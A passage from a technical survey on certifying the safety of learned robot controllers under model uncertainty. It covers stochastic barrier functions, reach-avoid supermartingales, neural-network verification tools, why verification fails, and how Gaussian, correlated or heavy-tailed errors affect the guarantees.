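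With the direct check, the certified area is smaller in the second test, which Junnarkar and colleagues attribute to having to certify every system that the uncertainty allows. The motor's torque limit is also consistent with a smaller area. Its full torque is 1.02 times the strongest pull of gravity, just enough to hold the arm horizontal. If it delivers only three quarters of that torque, it can hold the arm at rest up to about 50 degrees from upright, compared with about 67 degrees when an outside torque of 10 per cent works against it. But with the simple bounds in the first row, the certified area is larger in the second test. The certificates also had to establish different properties in the two tests, so the table does not isolate the effect of the amount of uncertainty.

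### Choosing the error bound

In all these calculations a smaller error bound gives a larger certified set, whether or not the real errors stay within the bound. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues call this a difficult trade-off for designers in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. A conservative bound shrinks the safe set and restricts what the learning controller may do. If the bound fails to capture how the real system moves, the guarantee may not apply to it.

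They let the designer choose the probability p with which the error bound should contain the true disturbance at each state. p plays the same role as σ̄ in SiMBL. They write that a p close to 1 may give a "small or even empty safe set", while a low p gives a larger set, but later measurements are more likely to cast doubt on its guarantee.

Fisac and colleagues observed both sides of the trade-off in a flight test in which a small quadrotor had to follow a path that came close to the floor. The test began with a deliberately cautious bound, which allowed for unexplained accelerations of up to 1.5 metres per second squared everywhere. After ten seconds of flight, a Gaussian process fitted to the data gave a new bound with p = 0.95, which enlarged the computed safe set. The new bound was not accurate enough. The measured disturbances repeatedly came close to its limits, and each time an online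 monitor handed control to a safety controller that kept the quadrotor away from the floor.

A third bound, based on the first 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set between the first two in size. The quadrotor then resumed its path, and the monitor did not have to intervene again. The quadrotor eventually left the first safe set but stayed inside the last one computed for the whole flight, so the first bound had excluded states in which it could fly safely.

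## Certificates that average over the noise

A worst-case condition for Gaussian noise needs a cut-off such as σ̄. A certificate can avoid the cut-off by limiting how much its function rises on average. The function may rise in some steps, even by a lot, as long as its expected value after one step is at most slightly higher than its current value. Such a certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that a whole run stays safe.

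### Stochastic barrier functions

A *stochastic barrier function* B gives every state a number that is zero or more and roughly measures danger. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, compare its role in proving safety to that of a Lyapunov function in proving stability. B must meet these conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
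- B(x) ≤ η at every permitted starting state.
- E[B(x(t+1))] ≤ B(x(t)) + β at every safe state x(t), where E is the average over the noise in that step.

The probability that the system stays safe for N steps is then at least

1 − (η + βN).

The bound follows from treating the state as frozen once it becomes unsafe. B starts at η or less. Each step raises its expected value by at most β, and B stays constant once the state is frozen, so after N steps its expected value is at most η + βN. B is at least 1 in every run that has become unsafe and never negative in the others, so the probability of having become unsafe is at most B's expected value, and therefore at most η + βN. Mazouz and colleagues credit the bound to a 1967 report by Harold Kushner.

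The conditions concern a single step from each state, so verification doesn't require calculating how uncertainty spreads over N steps. *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates* (2024) identifies this as the advantage of the approach. If β is zero, the values of B along a run form a *supermartingale*, a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

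### How much depends on the choice of B

Take a system with one state variable,

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t),

where w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It starts at 0 and is unsafe beyond |x| = 1. With B = x², η is zero. The expected value of B after one step is 0.64x² + σ², so B is expected to rise most at x = 0, by σ², and β can be σ². Over 100 steps the bound is 1 − 100σ², which is 0.99 for σ = 0.01, 0.91 for σ = 0.03 and zero for σ = 0.1.

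Yet at σ = 0.1 the system is very safe. The variance of x never exceeds σ²/(1 − 0.64), so its standard deviation stays below 0.167, and the edge of the safe region is at least six standard deviations away. A Gaussian variable falls six or more standard deviations from its mean about twice in a billion draws. By the union bound, the probability of leaving the safe region at any of the 100 steps is below about 2 in 10 million.

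The bound of zero therefore comes from the certificate. It allows for a rise of σ² at every step, although B is expected to rise by that much only at the target, and to fall wherever |x| is above 0.167. A higher power of x is flatter near the target and steeper near the edge, so the usual small movements around the target add less to it. For B = x⁴, the largest expected rise works out at 9.24σ⁴. An exponential does better still. For σ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the results are:

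| B(x) | Largest expected rise per step (β) | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 0.00092 | 0.908 |
| x⁶ | 0.00027 | 0.973 |
| x⁸ | 0.00011 | 0.989 |
| exp(16x² − 16) | 0.00000007 | 0.99999 |

The system and the noise are the same in every row. For the exponential, η is about 0.0000001 instead of zero, which barely matters.

### Reaching a target before anything goes wrong

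The bound 1 − (η + βN) falls as the time horizon N grows. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) point out in *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* that setting β to zero makes the guarantee hold over an unlimited horizon. With untruncated Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, however, this bound can only be zero, because the system eventually leaves the set.

A useful guarantee without a time limit is possible if the task ends when the system reaches a target. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the *reach-avoid supermartingale* for this purpose. It is a function V that is never negative, at most 1 at every starting state and at least M at every unsafe state. At all other states outside the target, its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount ε in each step.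 The system then reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least

1 − 1/M.

V starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever reaches M is at most 1/M. V also falls by ε per step on average and cannot become negative, so a run ends after at most 1/ε steps on average. With M = 20, the guaranteed probability is 95 per cent.

Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network and can train a controller along with it. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the idea to continuous time and to systems that must also stay in the target after reaching it. Its example is a pendulum with random disturbances and a neural controller. *Training with Hard Constraints*, also in continuous time, computes V's worst violation of the conditions in each cell of a grid and trains V to bring the total across cells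 to zero, which ensures that the conditions hold everywhere. This worked for systems with up to five state variables. For larger systems, with up to at least ten variables, the method relies on sampled states, and the conditions may fail in a small part of the state space.

Reinforcement learning may also provide certificates. It routinely estimates a controller's *value function*, the total reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting this function from its largest possible value gives a supermartingale certificate, provided the reward is suitable and some further conditions hold. Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly used expected future cost as their Lyapunov function. Abate and colleagues' theorem applies only to controllers that meet their specification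 with probability one, and they tested it on grid worlds with finitely many states. A value function learned from data is only an estimate, so the conditions still need to be checked.

### Barrier functions for neural network models

In the examples so far, the dynamics were simple enough to calculate the expected value of B by hand. For a learned model, Mazouz and colleagues combine the forward model and the controller into one neural network f, so that

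x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + v(t).

The noise v is Gaussian, with the same covariance at every state, whereas SiMBL's predicted noise varies with the state.

The method divides the safe set into regions. In each region, a program computes two linear functions of the state that are guaranteed to bound the network's output from below and above. An optimiser treats the output as unknown within those bounds and searches for the polynomial B that minimises η + βN. B must be a sum of squared polynomials, so it cannot be negative. The moments of v are known constants, so the expected value of B is also a polynomial, and the search becomes a convex optimisation problem.

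Their pendulum has to stay within 12 degrees of upright, starting within 5 degrees. With 480 regions and a polynomial of degree four, the certified probability fell as the network became deeper:

| Hidden layers | Certified probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.919 |
| 3 | 0.788 |
| 5 | 0.124 |

Much of the loss probably comes from looser limits on the output of deeper networks. For the five-layer network, using 1,920 regions raised the probability from 0.124 to 0.492. For the one-layer network, replacing the linear limits with constant ones lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.854, although the network and the noise stayed the same.

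Certification was harder with more state variables. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four, the best result without added control was 0.599, after almost four hours of computation. For a two-link pendulum with six variables, it was 0.088.

The published β values and probabilities fit the formula only for N = 1, so the guarantees appear to cover only a single step. For the two-layer pendulum network, β is 0.079, so the same B would give no guarantee over 13 steps.

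Where the certified probability is too low, Mazouz and colleagues add a correction to the control input in the regions where B is expected to rise too much, steering the predicted state towards the lowest point of B. With the linear limits, the correction brought β down to 0.000001 in every case, so a thousand steps would reduce the certified probability by only 0.001. It also raised that probability to their 0.95 threshold in all but two of the cases that had been below it. For the two-layer pendulum network with 480 regions, about a quarter of the regions needed a correction.

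### StochasticBarrier.jl

*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolbox that searches for barrier functions automatically. It handles linear and polynomial systems, and others, including neural networks, if the user can supply piecewise linear bounds. The noise must be Gaussian and added to the state.

Their benchmarks cover ten steps. One has two state variables that each follow 0.95x + w, and another models the fluid levels in two connected tanks. The certified probabilities depend strongly on the degree of B:

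| System | Standard deviation of noise | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Degree 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95x + w, two variables | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | – | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two tanks | 0.01 | – | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 | – |

For the first system, raising the degree from 12 to 30 left the certified probability at 0.99 but increased the computing time from 0.2 to 107 seconds. An older MATLAB program certified a probability of zero for both systems at every degree for which it produced a result. The bound for the same system and noise can therefore vary from 0 to 0.99 depending on the program.

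The toolbox also offers barriers that are constant within each cell of a grid. The expected value of the barrier B is the sum of its cell values, weighted by the probability of moving to each cell. These probabilities vary slightly within the starting cell, so the method assumes the worst combination. Linear programming finds the best cell values. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* and applied it to systems with up to eight state variables.

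In the toolbox's benchmarks, these barriers consistently outperformed polynomials. For a wheeled robot with four state variables and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, they gave useful bounds where polynomials gave none. Mazouz and colleagues (2025) choose the control input for each cell in the same linear program. They also note that, as the cells shrink, the certified probability approaches the best that any continuous B could give.

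### Bayesian networks and backward recursion

Wicker and colleagues calculate reach-avoid probabilities for Bayesian neural networks without looking for a single function B. They start at the last step, where the probability of success is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. They then work backwards through the steps and, for each small cell of the state space, calculate a lower bound on the probability of moving to cells from which success is likely. An exact version of this recursion would give the true probability for the model. The values depend on the time remaining, so the amount of computation grows with both the number of steps and the number of cells.

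Their bound averages over the network's possible weights, but assumes the worst value of the added noise within a range that contains 99 per cent of draws for each state variable. It counts every draw outside that range as a failure. With four state variables, by their formula, each step multiplies the bound by at most 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. However safe it is, a state that needs ten steps to reach the goal cannot get a certified probability above 0.67.

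Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object, with two position and two velocity variables, that had to reach a goal past obstacles. For controllers trained in the usual way, the certified probability averaged about 0.2 over all states in each of three obstacle layouts, while about 80 per cent of simulated runs succeeded. They then chose the control inputs to maximise the certified probability. This raised the averages to between 0.60 and 0.79, and at least 94 per cent of simulated runs succeeded. Certification took about six hours on 90 processor cores.

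An earlier version of the work, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, allows a more direct comparison, because the certified averages cover only the states where the simulated runs began:

| Simulated machine | Certified, original controller | Simulated, original controller | Certified, improved controller | Simulated, improved controller |
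|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Car | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Hovercraft | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

These simulations used the learned model, so the gaps measure how loose the bounds are and not how accurate the model is.

A higher certified probability can also come from a more confident model. In one obstacle layout, the average bound was 0.21 when Wicker and colleagues drew samples of the network's weights, and 0.40 when they fitted a Gaussian instead. Model uncertainty was five to ten times smaller with the fitted Gaussian, and such approximations are known to underestimate uncertainty. The success rates in simulation were much closer, at 79 and 83 per cent.

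### Rare large noise

A worst-case certificate for 0.8x + w is easy to find. If |x| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2, the next state is also within 1 of zero, so the safe region is robustly invariant. With σ = 0.03, the limit on |w| is 6.7 standard deviations, and the chance that any of 100 draws exceeds it is about 3 in a billion. The worst-case certificate therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than the 0.91 obtained from B = x².

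With σ = 0.1 the comparison reverses. The worst-case limit of 0.2 is now two standard deviations, and the chance that all 100 draws stay within it is about 1 per cent, whereas the exponential barrier certifies a safety probability of 99.999 per cent. The worst-case argument gives no guarantee once any draw exceeds 0.2, even if the state is at the target, where a push of 0.3 would do no harm. The barrier gives a higher figure because it accounts for both how likely a push is and where it would take the state.

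The exponential barrier relies on the whole shape of the bell curve, including its far ends, whereas B = x² needs only the mean and standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the noise is zero in 99 steps out of 100, on average, and otherwise pushes the state by just over 1 in either direction. Its standard deviation is also about 0.1, but the system leaves the safe region in 63 per cent of 100-step runs. The exponential barrier's figure of 99.999 per cent would be badly wrong for this noise.

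The bound from x² would still hold, but it is zero. A more careful calculation with the same B shows that, at σ = 0.1, the expected value of 1 − B falls by at most 1 per cent per step, which gives a bound of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, over 100 steps. Runs with the rare large pushes stay safe about that often, so a certificate that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the noise cannot guarantee a higher probability. Other methods, including the one in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025), estimate the quantities they need from noise data.

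Averaging also assumes that the noise has mean zero at every step, whatever the current state. If the model's prediction is too low by 0.21 at every step, with no other noise, the state passes 1 at the 14th step. An error of 0.21 is only 2.1 standard deviations when σ is 0.1, so one such error would not look unusual. The worst-case certificate does not cover an error of 0.21 either, but it covers any error up to 0.2, even one that repeats at every step. It requires a correct limit on the size of the error but no assumption about the error's distribution or independence.

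## What a failed verification tells you

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) notes that a controller may be safe even if nobody can certify it. Gallieri and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the learned set and controller are not safe because no pair of levels passes Algorithm 2. Part of the gap between safety and certification is unavoidable, because for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can always determine whether the system will reach an unsafe state.

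A check can fail because of the forward model, the assumed noise, the controller, the function V or the verification method. Gallieri and colleagues name only the model and the noise.

### Why suspicion falls on the model and the noise scale

SiMBL's check can fail because an inaccurate mean prediction puts the predicted region in the wrong place, or because a large σ̄ or predicted standard deviation makes the region too big.

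Without noise, the cubic system from the noise calculations follows x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.2x(t)³, and its state returns to the target from anywhere within 1 of it. If the forward model has learned 1.02 in place of 0.8, it predicts that the state moves away from the target wherever it starts, so no set passes verification, even with σ_w at zero. In SiMBL the controller trains on the same model, so it could learn to pull harder and cancel the predicted drift. If the motor is too weak for that, V rises at most states and training shrinks the set.

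Verification can also fail because the model is poor, even if its error estimate is accurate. If predictions are often off by 0.08, the region has to be at least that wide, and the cubic system has no certifiable set once the width exceeds 0.077. An oversized σ_w has the same effect even when predictions are good, because V then has to decrease despite disturbances that never occur.

If verification fails because the model is inaccurate, the model needs more data or a better structure, and lowering σ_w would only hide the error. If the model is accurate but σ_w is too large, the right repair is to lower σ_w, and more data help only as far as they reduce the predicted standard deviation.

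### The cubic system with a wrong model

Suppose now that the forward model is 0.8x + 0.2x³ with errors of up to r, while the real system has no noise and follows

x(t+1) = (0.8 + δ)x(t) + 0.2x(t)³.

Here δ is the error in the learned coefficient. If δ is positive, the real controller pulls the state back less strongly than the model predicts, and each prediction is off by δ|x|. The real state moves towards the target only if 0.2x² is less than 0.2 − δ, so the true safe edge is at

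|x| = √(1 − 5δ).

The check has no access to δ. It returns the edge e where the model's pull equals the assumed error r, so 0.2(e − e³) = r. This edge lies within the true one if e² ≤ 1 − 5δ, which is equivalent to δe ≤ r. The largest passing set is therefore correct exactly when r is at least the model error δe at that set's edge.

| δ | True safe edge | Values of r for which the largest passing set is correct |
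|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.0770 |
| 0.05 | 0.866 | 0.0433 to 0.0770 |
| 0.10 | 0.707 | 0.0707 to 0.0770 |
| 0.15 | 0.500 | none |

With δ = 0.05, a check at r = 0.08 fails because σ_w is too large, even though the real system is safe out to 0.866. Lowering σ_w until r = 0.06 gives a correct set with its edge at 0.786. Lowering it further, to r = 0.02, moves the edge to 0.946, beyond the true edge at 0.866. With δ = 0.10, r must lie within a range only 9 per cent wide to give a correct set.

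When δ is above 0.133, the true edge is closer to the target than the smallest edge the check can return, 0.577, so every r that passes gives a set that is too large. A smaller level set may still be valid. With δ = 0.15 and r = 0.07, the check would accept any interval around the target with a half-width between 0.429 and 0.714, and the real system never leaves those with a half-width of 0.5 or less. But Algorithm 2 favours the largest set, so it would return one that is too large.

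Part of the difficulty comes from using the same r at every state. If the model's reported error were exactly δ|x|, the check would return the true edge for any δ from zero up to 0.2. The direction of the error also matters. If δ is negative, the real pull is stronger than predicted, and every set that passes is valid, even with r = 0.

### Other causes of failure

Verification sometimes fails because the controller is unsafe. Gupta and Hwang trained forward models of a ground robot on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, and took three controllers at different stages of training for each model. They widened each model's predictions by three standard deviations of its error on validation data, and computed every position the robot could reach. By this calculation, all nine controllers could hit the same obstacle. Model error was unlikely to explain the result, because the largest standard deviation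 was 0.0012 in a space where the goal was 7.5 units from the start. Repeating the calculation with the true dynamics confirmed that all nine were unsafe.

The training had penalised collisions. Gupta and Hwang suggest that poorly chosen hyperparameters or a local optimum may have caused the failure. Neither more data nor longer training consistently increased the share of starting states from which the robot was safe.

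Training can also fail to find a valid certificate that exists for a controller, even when the controller needs no change. In every case study in *Training with Hard Constraints*, certificates trained in the ordinary way violated a condition at at least one sampled state. Adjusting only the last layer of each certificate network removed all the violations at the sampled states.

Verification can also fail because of the form of the certificate, as with the earlier two-variable system, which always converges although x₁² + x₂² certifies no set. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious case. To prove a 99.9999 per cent chance of reaching a target safely, a reach-avoid supermartingale must rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the unsafe ones. If a starting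 state and an unsafe state are one unit apart, the function has a slope of at least 999,999 somewhere between them, and checking it requires an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of the function, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. This gives the same guarantee, and they could verify probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

Loose bounds in the verifier can have a large effect by themselves, as when two methods gave results that differed 51-fold on the same pendulum controller. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) reports statistically verified safe regions 6 times larger than mathematically certified ones for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times larger for a quadrotor. Statistical verification gives a weaker guarantee, and the compared regions may not belong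 to the same controllers. Still, a small certified set is weak evidence that a controller is bad.

Finally, the motor may be too weak to recover from some states in the candidate set. Verification should then fail no matter how accurate the model is.

### Counterexamples and inconclusive results

Some verifiers report the states where a check failed, but these states do not always violate the certificate's conditions. The grid check that Chatterjee and colleagues describe is stricter than the certificate needs because, like Berkenkamp and colleagues' check, it includes a margin for the gaps between grid points. Its margin is τK, where τ is the grid spacing and K is a Lipschitz constant for the one-step change in V.

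If a point fails with this margin but passes without it, the result for that cell is inconclusive, and a finer grid may settle it. If the point fails even with τ = 0, a finer grid won't help, and Chatterjee and colleagues treat the point as a counterexample.

Both results occur in the cubic system with a perfect mean prediction, V = |x| and assumed errors of up to 0.03. From x = 0.5, the worst next value of V is 0.455, a decrease of 0.045. K is 2.4 between −1 and 1, so a spacing of 0.02 requires a decrease of 0.048 and the point fails. It passes with a spacing of 0.01. From x = 0.95, the worst next value is 0.961, so V rises in the worst case and the point fails at any spacing. Badings and colleagues save computation by refining the grid only where a finer grid could remove the violation.

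Other verifiers can also give inconclusive results. Some replace parts of a neural network with simpler bounds, and can then find an input that violates safety only under those bounds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) checks for this by running the exact network on that input. If the output is safe, the counterexample is spurious, and the bounds need tightening at the neurons where they disagree with the network. Solvers that tolerate a small numerical error can also return spurious counterexamples, which *Training with Hard Constraints* mentions as a cause of extra training rounds.

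Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that an inconclusive result reveals little about whether a certificate is valid. They tested 24 neural-network certificates for systems with known equations, using an older method that can only confirm a certificate and a new one that can also refute it. The older method returned "unknown" for 13 certificates, of which the new method proved nine valid and four invalid.

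Even a genuine counterexample refutes only the condition that the verifier tested. In the cubic system, V rises from the state 0.95 only if the assumed error of 0.03 occurs. Without that error, the real system moves to 0.931 and V falls. If V rises on the real system, the certificate is wrong there, but the controller may still be safe.

Algorithm 2 has no inconclusive cells because it evaluates V directly at each sampled state. A failing sample is always a real violation for the system the check runs on, either the simulator or the forward model. Drawing more samples can turn a pass into a failure but cannot remove a violation already found.

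### Finding the cause

Retraining everything after a failure may produce a pass without showing what was wrong. It may also make the result worse, since Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a new round of training is not guaranteed to improve on the previous one. Changing one part at a time makes the cause easier to identify, and it makes sense to begin with the tests that take the least effort.

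The first things to check are held-out error and coverage, because measuring them takes only recorded transitions. If the errors are far smaller than the predicted region throughout the candidate set, σ_w or σ̄ is probably too large. If many errors fall outside the region, the model needs repair first, because passing verification with that model would be weak evidence of safety. The transitions should come from the controller under test. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), each training round refits the model using new trajectories from the latest controller, which keeps the data close to the states that the controller visits.

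The next test is to sweep σ_w and σ̄, retraining V and the controller at each setting. The useful comparison is between the largest error bound that passes verification and the smallest that covers the held-out errors in the set it certifies. In the cubic system with δ = 0.05, these are 0.0770 and 0.0433, and any bound between them works. If no bound both passes and covers the errors, changing σ_w alone will not help. The model has to improve, its error estimate has to vary more accurately between states, or the certified set has to be smaller. Changing σ_w usually means retraining the forward model, while changing σ̄ does not. If two settings with the same product σ̄ · σ_w give different results, the likely reason is the retrained model or chance variation in training.

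Repeating the training and the check with zero noise separates the effect of the predicted region's size from the effect of its position. If the check passes, the mean predictions, the controller and V are compatible, so the original failure came from an error bound larger than the controller could counter. The coverage measurements then show whether the bound was too large or the controller was too weak for errors that really occur. If the check still fails, as it would with the model that learned 1.02 instead of 0.8, σ_w is not the only problem.

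Gallieri and colleagues also trained on the pendulum's exact equations, which is a stronger version of this test because it removes model error as well as noise. That training succeeded, so the likely cause of a collapse with the learned model would have been the model or its noise rather than the form of V or the controller.

If the check returns counterexamples, engineers can run the simulator or the real system from those states. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitor two kinds of violation separately, and the distinction is useful here:

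- If the run reaches an unsafe state, the controller is unsafe from that start.
- If the run stays safe but violates a condition of the certificate, the certificate is wrong. The controller may be safe, although a finite run cannot prove it.
- If neither happens, the counterexample probably came from the model's error, an excessive noise region or a loose bound.

On a real machine, such runs need a backup controller that can take over, as in the quadrotor test. The method in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) can give a warning, because it checks the certificate's conditions during operation in the regions the system is about to enter.

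When a run ends in an unsafe state, the mistake may have come much earlier. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. Their repair procedure first looks for a different action at the step where verification failed. If no action keeps the system safe, it goes back one step at a time, looking for an action that allows one more safe step. If it reaches the start without success, it returns "unknown". They repaired unsafe controllers in three benchmark tasks, changing each controller only in the parts of the state space where a repair required it.

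*Training with Hard Constraints* proves that if a certificate satisfies its conditions strictly, the measured violation goes to zero as the cells shrink, provided the bounds tighten with them. Violations that persist on ever finer grids are therefore evidence against the certificate. However, refining the verifier usually takes more computation, and the computer may run out of time or memory before the grid is fine enough to tell. The paper's method needed about 342,000 cells and 32 hours for a system with five state variables. An earlier method ran out of memory on a three-variable system that the paper's method certified in 11 minutes.

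The last test is to change the certificate while keeping the controller fixed, which Chatterjee and colleagues' framework allows. If a new V passes, the old one caused the failure. If several forms of V fail, the test is inconclusive, because another form might work. Similarly, the search in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) stops at a preset time limit, and reaching that limit does not show that no valid barrier function exists.

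### Lowering σ_w until the check passes

In the cubic system, skipping these tests and reducing σ_w until the check on the forward model succeeds provides no evidence about the real system. The check eventually passes whatever the value of δ, because every r below 0.077 passes. It passes even with δ = 0.25, when the real system moves away from the target from every state and has no safe set.

With δ = 0.10 and r = 0.10, the check fails. Halving σ_w lowers r to 0.05, which changes the condition V must meet but not the real system. The check now returns a set with its edge at 0.838, although the true edge is at 0.707. From 0.8, inside the supposedly safe set, the real state moves to 0.822 and then to 0.851, leaving the set in two steps.

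A coverage test can expose this mistake if its test states are spread across the accepted set. With r = 0.05, the prediction error exceeds the bound wherever |x| is above 0.5. If the states are spread evenly, about 40 per cent of the transitions fall outside the predicted region. If they instead follow a bell curve around the target with a standard deviation of 0.2, only 1.2 per cent do, and the measured coverage is almost 99 per cent. A controller that works well keeps the state near the target, so most of the data it produces is of this second kind.

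The test therefore needs enough transitions from near the edge of the accepted set, where the model must be accurate for the safety guarantee to hold. It also needs data that wasn't used to choose σ_w, because each extra value tried makes it more likely that one fits the test data by luck.

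## What independent Gaussian noise assumes

A coverage test counts how often errors fall outside the region, but it does not show how far outside they fall, whether they persist from step to step, or whether they shift several state variables in the same direction. SiMBL's forward model addresses all three by assuming that its errors are Gaussian and independent across state variables and time steps.

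### Errors in different state variables

If a robot arm with two joints picks up a load that the model leaves out, the load pulls both joints down, so the two errors usually have the same sign. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + ρ) along the direction in which both errors are equal, and √(1 − ρ) at right angles to it. With ρ = 0.9, these are 1.38 and 0.32, whereas both would be 1 if the errors were independent.

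The diamond that SiMBL uses in training makes the underestimate worse because it is narrowest along the diagonals. At σ̄ = 3, its edge is only 2.12 standard deviations from the centre in the shared direction, and it contains 93 per cent of independent errors but only 88 per cent of errors with a correlation of 0.9. At σ̄ = 2, the figures are 71 and 70 per cent. Correlation never reduces the coverage of the box around the diamond, which is 99.5 per cent for independent errors at σ̄ = 3.

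Even when the errors really are independent, the diamond's coverage falls quickly as state variables are added. At σ̄ = 3 it is:

| State variables | Diamond | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 93% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 74% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 47% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 97.3% |

A range of three standard deviations either side of the mean therefore covers 99.7 per cent of outcomes only for a single variable. The random shifts during training and the box in the sampled check partly compensate for the lower coverage with several variables.

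Gallieri and colleagues leave richer descriptions of uncertainty to future work. One option is a network that also predicts the correlations between errors. Describing the uncertainty would then take 3 numbers instead of 2 for two state variables, and 55 instead of 10 for ten. The diamond would tilt and stretch to match the errors but still have two corners per variable, so checking V would take about the same amount of computation. Estimating the correlations would require more data.

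### Errors that persist

Take a system that follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t), with a between 0 and 1. Independent errors with standard deviation σ partly cancel, and the state spreads around the target with a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − a²). A constant error of size σ accumulates to σ(1 + a + a² + …) = σ/(1 − a). The constant error thus displaces the state by

√((1 + a)/(1 − a))

times the spread from independent errors of the same size. The factor is 3 at a = 0.8 and 6.2 at a = 0.95. It grows with a because a slower controller gives the error more time to build up.

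Real model errors usually lie between these extremes. If errors k steps apart have correlation φᵏ, the multiplier becomes √((1 + aφ)/(1 − aφ)). At a = 0.8 it is 1.5 for φ = 0.5 and 2.5 for φ = 0.9. A good controller tends to push φ towards 1, because it holds the state in nearly the same place, where the model makes nearly the same mistake each time.

The earlier system 0.8x + w, with σ = 0.1 and a safe region out to |x| = 1, shows the effect on certificates. Suppose each run has a single error from the bell curve, which then applies at every step. The state drifts towards 5w, so it leaves the safe region if |w| is above 0.2, which happens in 4.6 per cent of runs. Over 100 steps, the probabilities of staying safe are:

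| Error | Worst-case certificate for errors up to 0.2 | Exponential barrier | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New at each step | 1% | 99.999% | above 99.9999% |
| Constant within a run | 95.4% | 99.999% (not valid) | 95.4% |

When the errors are constant, one run in 22 fails, although the barrier function bounds the failure rate at about one in 100,000. The worst-case certificate is exact for constant errors but nearly useless for independent ones. The error in a learned model of a deterministic machine repeats, which favours a worst-case condition such as SiMBL's.

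### Which guarantees need independence

The types of guarantee place different demands on the errors:

| Guarantee | What has to be true of the errors |
|---|---|
| Worst-case decrease of V | The error lies in the predicted region at every state in the certified set |
| Limited expected rise of a barrier function | At each step, whatever happened before, the error has the assumed distribution |
| Product of step probabilities | At each step, whatever happened before, coverage is at least the stated figure |
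| Union bound over steps | Coverage at each step is at least the stated figure, but errors may depend on each other |

With one state variable and σ̄ = 3, coverage is 99.73 per cent per step. If that holds at each step regardless of the past, the chance that the predicted regions contain the state for 100 steps in a row is 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or 76 per cent. For 1,000 steps it is 7 per cent. The union bound, which doesn't require independence, gives at least 73 per cent for 100 steps, so the assumption makes little difference for short runs. For 1,000 steps the union bound gives no guarantee.

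Compounding has a much larger effect on the two-variable diamond, whose 93 per cent coverage per step gives a 0.1 per cent chance of no miss in 100 steps. The state can stay in the safe set despite a miss, so the true probability of staying safe may be far higher, but the worst-case argument cannot prove that.

Raising σ̄ restores the probability but shrinks the certified set. Covering all 100 steps with 99 per cent probability in one variable requires a σ̄ of about 3.9. In the cubic system with σ_w · dt = 0.02, this makes the error bound r about 0.078, just above 0.077, where the certified set disappears.

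For a deterministic system like SiMBL's, however, multiplying step probabilities is misleading, because a prediction that is covered once is covered on every visit to the same state and input. A trajectory that passes through an uncovered patch will always have a miss there, even if average coverage over the set is 99.73 per cent.

### Heavy tails and several modes

A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom is a standard example. Its errors exceed three standard deviations 1.2 per cent of the time, against 0.27 per cent for a Gaussian. If errors are independent, the chance of staying within three standard deviations for 100 steps is 31 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a Gaussian. The relative difference is larger beyond five standard deviations, where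 errors occur about once in 750 draws instead of once in 1.7 million.

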